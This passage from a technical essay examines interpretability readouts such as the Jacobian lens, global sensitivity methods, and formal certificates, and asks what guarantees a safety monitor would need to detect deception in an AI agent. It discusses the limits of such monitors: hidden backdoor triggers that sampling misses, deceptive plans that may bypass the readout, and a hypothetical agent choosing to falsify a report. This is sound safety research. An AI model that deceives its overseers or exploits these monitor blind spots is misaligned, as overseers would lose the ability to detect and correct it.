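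- **Language switching (6.0 against 9.9).** The model answered a distressed English message in Russian. One claim was that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker from the start, but the lens showed no Russian-related words that early.

The correct answers came from an earlier analysis that used natural language autoencoders, so the comparison favours them. On the Russian example, the J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the other tool may have reported one that wasn't there. The comparison also didn't test the investigator without a readout tool, and some of these claims can be partly guessed from the transcript. The scores therefore rank the tools on this small set of cases, but don't measure how much any of them adds to a careful reading of the transcript.

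## Methods that look beyond a single point

The Jacobian lens already uses more than one point, because it averages slopes over many texts. But how a method combines slopes from different points matters as much as how many points it uses. Engineers met this problem in global sensitivity analysis, the field whose methods they use to find which inputs matter in simulations of river floods, structures and living cells.

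What we can infer from one gradient depends on which functions we consider possible. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the function could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at one point do not constrain its values at any finite set of other points. If the gradient is bounded and changes smoothly, the same information constrains the function elsewhere. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for a large language model, so the practical alternative is to examine more points.

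The function f = x₁x₂, with each input drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, illustrates how the methods differ. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (0, 0) at the origin. A gradient readout there would suggest that neither input matters, although changing both together can move the output anywhere between −1 and 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. The score of feature i is the distance the feature moves, multiplied by its average slope on the way:

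IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

This fixes the saturation problem. In the earlier example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero. But between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the distance and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output.

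Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. In one application, the scores showed that a network for classifying questions associated the word "charles" with yes/no questions.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For the input (1, 1), where x₁x₂ equals 1, three baselines give three different answers:

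| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three correctly account for the change from that baseline. In the last row, each slope goes from −1 to +1 along the line and averages zero, so the method gives neither input any credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives a near-zero output and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a zero vector for each token. A neutral activation in the middle of a language model is harder to define. The straight line between two activations also passes through mixtures of them that the model may never produce.

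The choice of path also matters. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂, the output changes only during the second step, so x₂ gets all the credit. The straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path, so the scores still add up to the change in output but may lose this symmetry. The gradient may also not exist anywhere on the path, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out for networks with ReLU or max functions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

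### Elementary effects

Max Morris, a statistician, proposed a method in 1991 that needs no baseline. It takes finite steps from many starting points spread over the whole range of inputs. An elementary effect is the change in output when one input moves by a step Δ, divided by the size of the step:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

For x₁x₂, moving x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 while x₂ stays at 0.8 changes the output from −0.4 to 0.4, so the elementary effect is 0.8. It always equals x₂, whatever the step. Over many random starting points, we can summarize the effects of x₁ in three ways:

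- **Signed mean, μ:** 0, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel.
- **Mean absolute effect, μ\*:** 0.5.
- **Spread, σ (the standard deviation):** 0.58.

Morris's original method used the mean, μ, and the spread, σ, of an input's effects. A small μ with a large σ indicates that an input matters but that its effect changes with its own value or with the other inputs. Someone who ranked inputs by μ alone would discard both inputs here. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) reports that Campolongo and colleagues introduced μ\* in 2007 to stop effects of opposite sign from cancelling.

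Kucherenko and Iooss object to the large steps and prefer true derivatives, because the method can miss any effect much narrower than Δ. But large steps have an advantage on a function with wide plateaus, since they can cross a boundary that the slopes at most points don't reveal.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output. They start by writing f as a constant, plus a function of each input alone, plus a function of each pair, and so on. When the inputs are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of f. Two kinds of index follow for each input:

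- first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)
- total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of variance that input xᵢ explains alone. It is computed by averaging the output over all the other inputs while xᵢ is held fixed, then measuring how much that average varies with xᵢ. The total index also includes every interaction that involves xᵢ. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes it as the fraction of variance that would remain if all the other inputs were fixed.

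For x₁x₂, fixing x₁ and averaging over x₂ gives zero for every value of x₁, so the first-order index of x₁ is 0. With x₂ fixed, the variance of x₁x₂ is x₂²/3, which averages 1/9 over x₂. The overall variance is also 1/9, so the total index of x₁ is 1. Both indices are the same for x₂. The two total indices add up to 2 because both include the same interaction, which accounts for all the variance.

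When f is linear in xᵢ, the two indices are equal only if the slope with respect to xᵢ is the same for all values of the other inputs. This example also shows a slip in Kucherenko and Iooss, who state that linearity in xᵢ is enough.

To estimate the total index Tᵢ of input i, we draw a random point, replace input i with a fresh random value, and run f on both points. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the variance of f, estimates Tᵢ. Because the differences are squared, positive and negative ones can't cancel as they can in the signed mean. The output can be any number a researcher cares about, and in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) it can be a prediction or a measure of the network's error.

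### Mean squared derivatives and the Poincaré inequality

Derivative-based global measures average the squared slope over all inputs:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

For x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the average of x₂² is 1/3. This number has no natural scale, but it gives an upper limit on the total Sobol index through the Poincaré inequality. The inequality formalizes a simple idea, which is that a function can't vary much over an interval if its slope is small everywhere. For a function g that averages zero over an interval of length L,

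E[g²] ≤ (L²/π²) × E[(g′)²]

when the input is uniform. The link to Sobol indices takes four steps, which *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) sets out in a more general form:

1. Fix every input except xᵢ, and subtract the average of f over xᵢ. Call the result g(xᵢ).
2. By construction, g averages zero and has the same slope as f.
3. Apply the Poincaré inequality to g.
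4. Average both sides over the other inputs and divide by Var(f). The left side becomes the total index.

The result is Tᵢ ≤ (L²/π²) × νᵢ / Var(f). In the example, L is 2, so the limit is 0.405 × (1/3) / (1/9), or about 1.22. The true value is 1. No total index can exceed 1, so this limit does not rule out any possible value, but unlike the signed average, it is consistent with both inputs being important.

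The limit is more useful when it is small. If we add a weak third input, so that f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the mean squared slope for x₃ is 0.01 and the limit on its total index is 0.035. We can then safely ignore x₃ if 3.5% of the variance doesn't matter to us. Its true share is 2.9%. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends the method for this kind of screening because it takes little computation.

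A large mean squared slope doesn't show that an input is important. In f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂), the sine term has a mean squared slope of about 2, compared with 1 for x₁, but it accounts for only about 0.015% of the variance of f.

Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the inequality to a broad class of input distributions. Kucherenko and Iooss also describe a version that gives more weight to slopes near the middle of the range. For x₁x₂, this version gives a limit of exactly 1.

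### The signed average in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians with their signs, as Morris's original μ does with elementary effects. Positive and negative effects should therefore be able to cancel in the lens, which is the problem μ\* was introduced to fix. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two components of a middle-layer activation, each with mean zero, and the later layers add x₁x₂ to a word's logit. The average slope of that logit is zero for both components, so neither affects the word's score in the lens, even if their product determines whether the model says the word. Attention creates many such products in a transformer.

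Using medians instead of means doesn't address this problem, because the median slope in the example is also zero. Gurnee and colleagues got similar readouts with both.

Morris's measures also offer a simple way to interpret the coherence factors that Ostrow and colleagues use to explain when effects cancel in the lens. For a single output, their average response size is the mean absolute effect, μ\*, and the product of their two coherence factors is |μ|/μ\*. In the example, this ratio is 0/0.5 = 0, so the direction has no coherence.

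To find directions that the lens misses for this reason, we could compare its signed average with an average of squares. For any direction v,

E[‖Jv‖²] = ‖E[J]v‖² + (variance of Jv across contexts)

The lens keeps only the average Jacobian, E[J], so it discards the last term. For x₁x₂, the left side is 1/3 along either input, and the discarded term accounts for all of it. If a direction has a large left side and a small first term on the right, it affects the output strongly, but its effect varies with context.

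In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) computed the squared average for DINOv2-S, a trained network that converts images into vectors, to measure how different two images look to a person. They averaged JᵀJ over 100 unlabelled images, where J is the Jacobian from each patch's activation after the first of 12 blocks to the final output. They then kept the 64 of 384 directions with the largest average squared effects, which account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. Measuring image differences only along these directions raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.784 to 0.850 on a standard dataset. The calculation took 35 seconds because they backpropagated a few random combinations of outputs instead of computing every row of the Jacobian.

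A squared average could not replace the one in the lens because it would lose the sign. It would show that a direction matters, but not whether the direction makes a word more or less likely. The lens can list words because its average keeps the signed effects that are consistent across contexts. A squared average would be more useful as a second measurement, showing how much the word list leaves out.

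### Reducing the cost

Estimating both Sobol indices for every one of d inputs takes N(d + 2) runs, where N is the number of random points. For an activation with 4,096 components and N = 1,000, that is about 4.1 million runs for one layer and token position. The other methods need much less computation:

| Method | Computation for 4,096 inputs |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients |
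| Mean squared derivatives, 1,000 points | 1,000 gradients |
| Elementary effects, 10 starting points | 40,970 runs |
| Sobol indices, 1,000 points | 4,098,000 runs |

A gradient covers every input at once and, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, requires at most four to six times as much computation as running the model. But it covers only one output, while each run used in sampling gives all of them. This advantage of sampling matters for a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, where each logit needs its own gradient.

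#### Grouping inputs

The simplest way to save runs is to vary several inputs together. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided each image into an 11 × 11 grid and treated each of the 121 squares as one input. They faded the squares towards a plain background by random amounts, ran the classifier, and estimated each square's total index. With N = 32, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image.

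They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with gray and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell, with lower scores being better. On one network, Sobol indices scored 0.121 and integrated gradients 0.123. On the other three, integrated gradients did better by about 0.014. Sobol indices beat the plain gradient on all four, though only narrowly on one, and took about 6.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for the plain gradient. Examining more of the input space therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking than following a well-chosen path. Sobol indices also have the advantage of working without access to the network's internals.

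Grouping also hides detail. If a square has a large index, we don't know which of its pixels are responsible.

#### Choosing directions

Another way to save runs is to find a few directions that account for most of the output's response. The active-subspace method, which Constantine and colleagues described in 2014, averages ∇f∇fᵀ, a matrix of products of pairs of slopes. The leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions along which the output changes most in the mean-square sense. Saini and colleagues apply the same idea to a network with many outputs.

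For f = (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)², with the same uniform inputs, the gradient always points along (0.6, 0.8) or directly against it. These opposite gradients cancel, so the signed average is zero, but the matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is exactly that direction. We can then study f as a function of the single variable 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. For x₁x₂, both eigenvalues are 1/3, so we can't drop either direction.

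If 64 directions were enough for a language model's activation, Sobol indices with N = 1,000 would take 66,000 runs instead of 4.1 million. That would still be too slow for a monitor that checks every token, but feasible for an audit. Directions chosen from derivatives can also miss a boundary if no sampled point lies near it.

Researchers can instead choose directions from the data and test them experimentally. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) adds random noise along the principal components of a transformer's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most, and measures the change in the next token's log-probability. The noise is 1% of the activation's length. If the activation is on a plateau, noise this small may reveal little more than a gradient would.

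### The choice of inputs

A global measure depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function. If we draw x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, the function x₁x₂ stays the same, but its average slope rises from 0 to 0.5, the first-order index rises from 0 to 0.43, and the total index falls from 1 to 0.57.

Fel and colleagues ran into this problem with text. Their random masks removed about half the words of a film review at a time. On the language model BERT, the resulting importance scores identified important words less well than removing one word at a time did (0.662 against 0.531, where lower is better). Removing far fewer words with each mask improved the result to 0.527. Removing half the words often deleted the ones that supported the classification, so the original importance scores reflected how the network handles badly damaged text.

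Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many local methods differ mainly in this choice. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the network over some neighbourhood of the input:

- The plain gradient uses a neighbourhood that shrinks to the input itself.
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, uses a cloud of fixed width.
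- Integrated gradients use scaled-down copies of the input, when the baseline is zero.
- LIME, SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over the whole input space that any explanation of the chosen type, such as a linear function, can achieve. However accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

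For x₁x₂, the best linear fit near the origin is the zero function. Its error is at most 0.0001 when both inputs are within 0.01 of the origin, but it reaches 1 at the corners of the square. No linear function has a smaller worst-case error over the whole square, because the output is +1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two.

The proof works by finding a bad input and building a neighbourhood around it, which may not be one that anyone cares about. The theorem also places no limit on explanation methods when the network is linear, since d is then zero. Its practical lesson is that no method is best on every neighbourhood, so a researcher has to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method. To predict the effect of deleting a word, for example, it makes sense to fit the explanation to texts with words deleted.

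### Activations that depend on one another

Standard Sobol indices assume independent inputs, but the components of an activation are not independent. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple linear formulas could accurately predict one attention head's activations from those of a few others. It used about 30,000 token activations from each of three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters.

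Dependence between inputs can reverse the first-order and total indices. With independent inputs, the indices of x₁ were 0 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the output x₁x₂ is x₁². Knowing x₁ then determines the output, so its first-order index is 1. Knowing x₂ also determines the output, which leaves no variance for x₁ to explain, so the total index of x₁ is 0.

The usual estimator would give neither answer. It replaces x₁ with a fresh value but keeps x₂, which creates pairs such as (0.9, −0.4) that never occur. The resulting estimate is 1.75, which is impossible for a true total index. In a neural network, this replacement can create activations that the model never normally produces, so the index partly measures how the model behaves when disrupted.

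In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) adapted Sobol indices to language models with this problem in mind. They tested the 24 attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, replacing the block's output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They chose that prompt from the ten most similar by the model's confidence and the sizes of its layers' contributions. For each block, they averaged the squared change in a logit difference over 500 pairs of prompts and divided by twice the variance of the logit difference.

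On questions about facts, the first MLP block ranked first of the 24, but the improved form of attribution patching, AtP\*, ranked it 13th. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing the block's output with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th.

Setting the block's output to zero, which is a real intervention, also ranked it only ninth, so this result doesn't show that the gradient made a large error. Measured by squared change, wrong content in this block did 2.3 times as much damage as no content, so the ranking depends on which intervention the researcher has in mind. On a task about identifying people in a sentence, the rankings largely agreed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important group for facts was again in the first layer, but it was the attention block.

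Guo and colleagues also bound the gap between their index and an ideal Sobol index:

gap ≤ (16B × ε_int + 3ε_dep) / v₀

Here B is the largest possible output, v₀ is a lower limit on the ideal variance, ε_int measures how far a swap falls short of the ideal replacement, and ε_dep measures the dependence between groups. Matching similar prompts reduces ε_int but not ε_dep. The bound can be loose. With B = 10, v₀ = 4 and ε_int = 0.01, it allows a gap of 0.4 even if the groups are independent, on an index that runs from 0 to 1.

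They therefore treat any estimate above 1 as a warning that the swaps have produced unrealistic activations or that the estimate is unstable. No estimate exceeded 1 in the factual task, but the estimate for the first attention block did in a task about repeated sequences. An estimate below 1 is weaker evidence that neither problem is present, because an unrealistic activation can also have a small effect.

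### Narrow boundaries and rare events

Mean squared derivatives work badly when the output is flat almost everywhere. Let x be uniform from −1 to 1, and let f be 0 below −0.001 and 1 above 0.001, with a straight ramp in between. The slope is 500 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, so the true mean squared slope is 250, and the Poincaré limit is about 405. But if we sample 100 random points, there is a 90% chance that none lands on the ramp. The estimated mean squared slope and limit are then both zero, although x controls the output completely. Sobol's method would find the effect easily, because about half of its random replacements cross the ramp.

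The Poincaré inequality holds for the exact average, but an average estimated from a sample can be too low. In a test with four inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated upper limits could fall below the true total indices when they used fewer than 30 points.

Sobol indices fail in a different case, when an input variable almost never takes the value that matters. Suppose a hidden trigger appears in one input in a million and raises the output by 10, while the rest of the output is x₁x₂. The trigger accounts for about 0.09% of the variance, so even its exact total index is close to zero. A sample of 1,000 inputs has only a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger.

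Researchers have tried variance-based methods on networks with triggers of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting such triggers, describes applying Sobol indices and a related method to a network's parameters instead of its inputs. It identifies the number of model evaluations required as a fundamental challenge. The trigger's rarity also remains a problem, because a parameter that matters only when the trigger is present will appear unimportant unless the test inputs contain it.

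## What guarantees a safety monitor would need

How much we should demand of a readout depends on how we intend to use it. A hidden trigger that no test input contains is a nuisance for someone studying how a network works, but a much bigger problem for a developer who releases a model because a monitor detected no problem. We could demand at least four different guarantees.

Suppose a monitor applies the Jacobian lens to an AI agent's activations and raises an alarm when words such as "fake" or "secretly" rank highly. Its developer might want any of these guarantees:

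- **Range:** the readout comes with a stated set of perturbations for which its predictions hold. For example, removing up to 3 units of "fake" changes a certain logit as predicted, give or take 0.1.
- **Coverage:** whatever matters in the computation shows up in the readout. If no such word appears, the agent isn't planning to deceive anyone.
- **Known error rates:** on the transcripts it will actually meet, the monitor misses at most 1% of the deceptive ones and flags at most 1% of the rest.
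- **Stability:** the other guarantees still hold after the developer retrains the model or users start sending different inputs.

A monitor can have one of these guarantees without the others. It might catch 99% of deceptive transcripts even though nobody can predict what removing the "fake" direction would do. Another monitor might make exact predictions at any distance but miss most of what the agent is doing.

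| Guarantee | Can a gradient readout supply it? | Can a global method supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Only with a proved limit on curvature or slope | It can estimate a range from samples but not prove one |
| Coverage | No | Only on average, for the inputs sampled |
| Known error rates | No, this takes labelled cases | No, this takes labelled cases |
| Stability | No, someone has to test again | No, someone has to test again |

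### From a slope to a certified radius

Mathematics can help most with the guarantee of range. The remainder bound already limits the error of a linearization, and we can use it to compute a distance within which the model's answer cannot change.

Let m be the margin, the gap between the logit of the model's answer and that of the runner-up. Let s be the length of the margin's gradient at the current activation, and let M be a limit on the margin's curvature throughout the region we care about. In the worst case, we move in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and the margin bends downwards as sharply as M allows. After a distance r, it is still at least

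m − s × r − (M/2) × r²

The answer cannot flip while this is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = (√(s² + 2Mm) − s) / M

With a margin of 2, a slope of 1 and a curvature limit of 0.5, the radius is (√3 − 1)/0.5, or about 1.46. The linear estimate leaves out the curvature term and gives 2/1 = 2. Someone who trusted that estimate at a distance of 1.8 would expect a remaining margin of 0.2, but the true margin could be as low as −0.61.

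The two figures can be much further apart. All four rows of this table assume a margin of 2.

| Slope | Curvature limit | Linear estimate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.5 | No limit | 2.83 |
| 0 | 50 | No limit | 0.28 |

The last row resembles an activation on a plateau with a sharp edge. Judging by the gradient alone, no perturbation matters, but the proof covers only a short distance. If there are several possible answers, we repeat the calculation for each and keep the smallest radius.

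A Lipschitz bound is a simpler alternative. It limits the slope itself, not how fast the slope changes, so it also works for ReLU networks, which have kinks. If the margin is m and its slope never exceeds L, the answer cannot flip within a distance of m/L. For a margin of 2 and an L of 4, that distance is 0.5.

It is hard to find a Lipschitz bound L that is both valid and small. The simplest method is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two activations, and multiply these factors together. If each of 30 layers can at most double the difference, L is 2³⁰, or about a billion. A margin of 2 then gives a certified radius of about two billionths, which is valid but too small to be useful. The network's real sensitivity is usually far lower than this bound, because the directions one layer stretches most are rarely those the next layer stretches most.

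### Bounds that follow a whole set of inputs

Bound propagation gives tighter results by tracking a particular set of inputs through the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes several versions. Interval bound propagation, which takes the least computation, records the lowest and highest value each number can take at each layer.

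Intervals quickly become too wide because they don't record how the numbers are related. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the interval for the sum is −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2.

A method called CROWN avoids this by bounding the output with two linear functions of the original input, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. A gradient readout uses a single linear function, tangent to the network's output at one point. In the earlier example of a ReLU at x = −0.1, that line is flat at zero. If x can range from −1 to 1, CROWN's upper line is (x + 1)/2, which correctly allows an output of 1 at x = 1. This bound is loose between the endpoints. At x = 0, it allows 0.5 although the true output is 0.

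When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier then splits the set into smaller pieces, for instance by treating a ReLU's on and off states separately, and tries again on each piece. This always reaches an answer eventually, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

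Memory is another obstacle. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 GB for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors. One method nearly halved peak memory but had to use plain intervals in some places, which shifted the bounds by more than 700 in a six-layer network. Another cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds.

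#### How large a network the proofs reach

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the benchmarks that leading verification tools attempt. One uses the image classifier VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, with perturbations that range from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, almost 2,900 times as many as VGG16.

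Parameter counts understate the gap, because transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they replace layer normalization with an alternative that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of small test images correctly. The task is to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 cannot change the model's classification.

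Another benchmark requires a tool to prove that a network's output stays within a stated error of a linear model throughout a given region, which is almost exactly the range guarantee that a gradient readout lacks. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway and has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the camera image. So people do prove error bounds for linear approximations, but on problems that are very small compared with one layer of a language model.

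Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different function from the one that runs, because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules to deal with borderline cases, in which one tool proves a property and another finds a counterexample that exists only because of a numerical tolerance. They say the new rules make the verdicts reproducible but cannot stop them from depending on the software that runs the network.

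#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier and doesn't require analysing the network's layers.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every component, and a share p of the noisy copies gives the top answer. The hardest case for the guarantee is a flat boundary, with every other answer on the far side. For the noise to cross it with probability 1 − p, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The smoothed answer therefore cannot flip within

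r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If 1,000 noisy runs all agree, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of 2.75σ. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take more than 150 million runs that all agree.

The method can be applied to networks of any size, but it is poorly suited to activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 64σ, about 23 times the radius the method certifies. To certify a move of 5% of the activation's length, we would have to add noise slightly longer than the activation itself and still get the same answer nearly every time. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original model, so a developer who wanted one would have to deploy the smoothed version and do all those runs.

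### Proofs about attention heads and circuits

Certificates usually concern a network's final output, but an auditor may also want to know whether an internal mechanism is reliable. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that certain properties of attention heads hold under every small perturbation of a text's token vectors. For example, they prove that a head still attends most to the same token, or that certain tokens still receive at least a given share of its attention.

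Their bounds use the fact that attention weights add up to one. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so we could not prove that the first is larger. But the lower limits add up to 1, so each weight must be at its lower limit, and the first is 0.2 larger than the second.

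Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detecting repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, the first head attended to the expected token every time and the second did so 36 times. For perturbations of up to 0.0005 per component, the proof that the head would still attend to the expected token succeeded on all 60 prompts for the first head and on only one for the second. Both heads had the same published description, but only the first matched it reliably near these inputs. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the mechanism can fail, since the bound may be loose. In a small test model, however, first-layer proofs succeeded almost exactly as often as a direct search for counterexamples found none.

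Zhang and colleagues also certified circuits, groups of components that perform a task together. The two published heads passed together on one of 60 prompts, while another pair passed on all 60, even with twice the perturbation. The approach can also correct a misleading gradient. In a small transformer with two heads, the head with the smaller gradient looked safe to remove, but removing it reduced the model's accuracy under perturbation more than removing the other head did.

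These neighbourhoods, with perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates for GPT-2 do not extend to changing a single word. For the very small model BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues instead used a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a monitor would encounter. Across three such sets, they could certify the top attention target for 43–57% of cases in one head and 0–57% in the other.

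Beyond the first layer, the method linearizes the preceding layers with a Jacobian and adds a term for the linearization error. The proved limit on that error is very loose. In a four-layer test network, it was at least 75 times larger than an estimate from sampled points. For the larger models, Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the sampled estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is encouraging. But sampling can miss a narrow boundary, so I would not call these results proofs as the first-layer ones are.

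The approach scales to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), taking about 45 minutes per example. A search found no counterexample in 90.9% of the cases, but the approach certified 41.1%, so about half remain undecided.

### Guaranteeing only the direction of an effect

A monitor may not need to know the exact size of an effect. The method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs only its sign. The paper studies models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The method splits the output of each attention head into a part from the image and a part from the text, and uses one gradient to estimate the effect of switching off each part. When the two parts push the answer in opposite directions, the method may weaken the text part.

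Let O be the part they switch off, and let L limit how fast the gradient changes as they turn that part down from full strength to zero. The error of the estimate is then at most

(L/2) × ‖O‖

This is the remainder bound in another form, because L is at most M‖O‖ if the curvature never exceeds M. If the estimated effect is larger in magnitude than the maximum error, its sign must be correct. For example, with ‖O‖ = 2 and L = 0.5, the error is at most 0.5. The true effect must then be positive if the estimate is 0.8, but it might not be if the estimate is 0.3.

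Cheng and colleagues assume that such an L exists but do not compute it for their models, so the condition doesn't certify any particular head. Instead, they tested the estimates against the real effects for 1,600 head-question pairs across 50 questions. The sign was right for 93.1% of the image parts and 90.4% of the text parts, and both signs were right for 86.7% of the pairs. That is accurate enough for choosing which heads to weaken, where an occasional mistake does little harm, but it would be a poor guarantee because about one pair in eight has at least one wrong sign.

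In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) use direct search to measure how far a model's activations must move along a J-lens vector before its answer changes. They increase the push in steps of 1% of the activation's length. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of trivia questions, the average push needed was 15% when the answer was correct and 5% when it was wrong. Across three models and five datasets, the size of the push distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75.

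A search like this finds one perturbation that flips the answer, which gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip. A certificate proves a lower bound on that distance. For current language models, we can get the upper bound fairly easily, but the lower bound is either missing or close to zero.

### Why bounds cannot supply coverage

If somebody solved all these problems and gave us a tight certificate for a large model, we would know how far the output could move under any perturbation in some set, but not whether the readout shows everything the model is using.

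Suppose a linear network computes a logit as h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃, and a readout has words for the first two components but not the third. The curvature is zero, so every first-order prediction is exact at any distance, but the readout omits the component with the largest effect. A tighter error bound can't fix this omission, because the first-order error is already zero.

A certificate may be strongest when the model has chosen a harmful action. Suppose an agent has decided to falsify a report, and this option leads honest reporting by 8 logits. With the slope of 1 and curvature limit of 0.5 used above, the certified radius grows from 1.46 to 4. This proves that the plan to falsify is hard to disturb, so it would be backwards to treat the larger radius as a sign of safety.

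We can test coverage by holding the readout fixed and changing the rest of the activation. If the model's behaviour changes, the readout left out something that affects behaviour. Some of the experiments described earlier do roughly this, and the Jacobian lens fails them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the part of the activation outside J-space determined whether the model adopted a value from its prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked line lengths without any number appearing in the lens's readout.

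These failures rule out complete coverage, but it could still be true that any elaborate plan to deceive someone has to pass through J-space, even if counting characters does not. Removing J-space nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer two-step questions, which makes this more plausible.

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* recommends the lens for flagging transcripts at scale with little computation, but does not claim that monitoring J-space is sufficient or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. The reasons, described earlier, are that a habit reinforced by training may bypass J-space and that a plan's central concept may have no one-token name.

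Gurnee and colleagues also mention that they do not know what causes a representation to enter J-space. This gap seems to me at least as important. We would need to know the cause to argue that a deceptive plan *must* appear in the readout.

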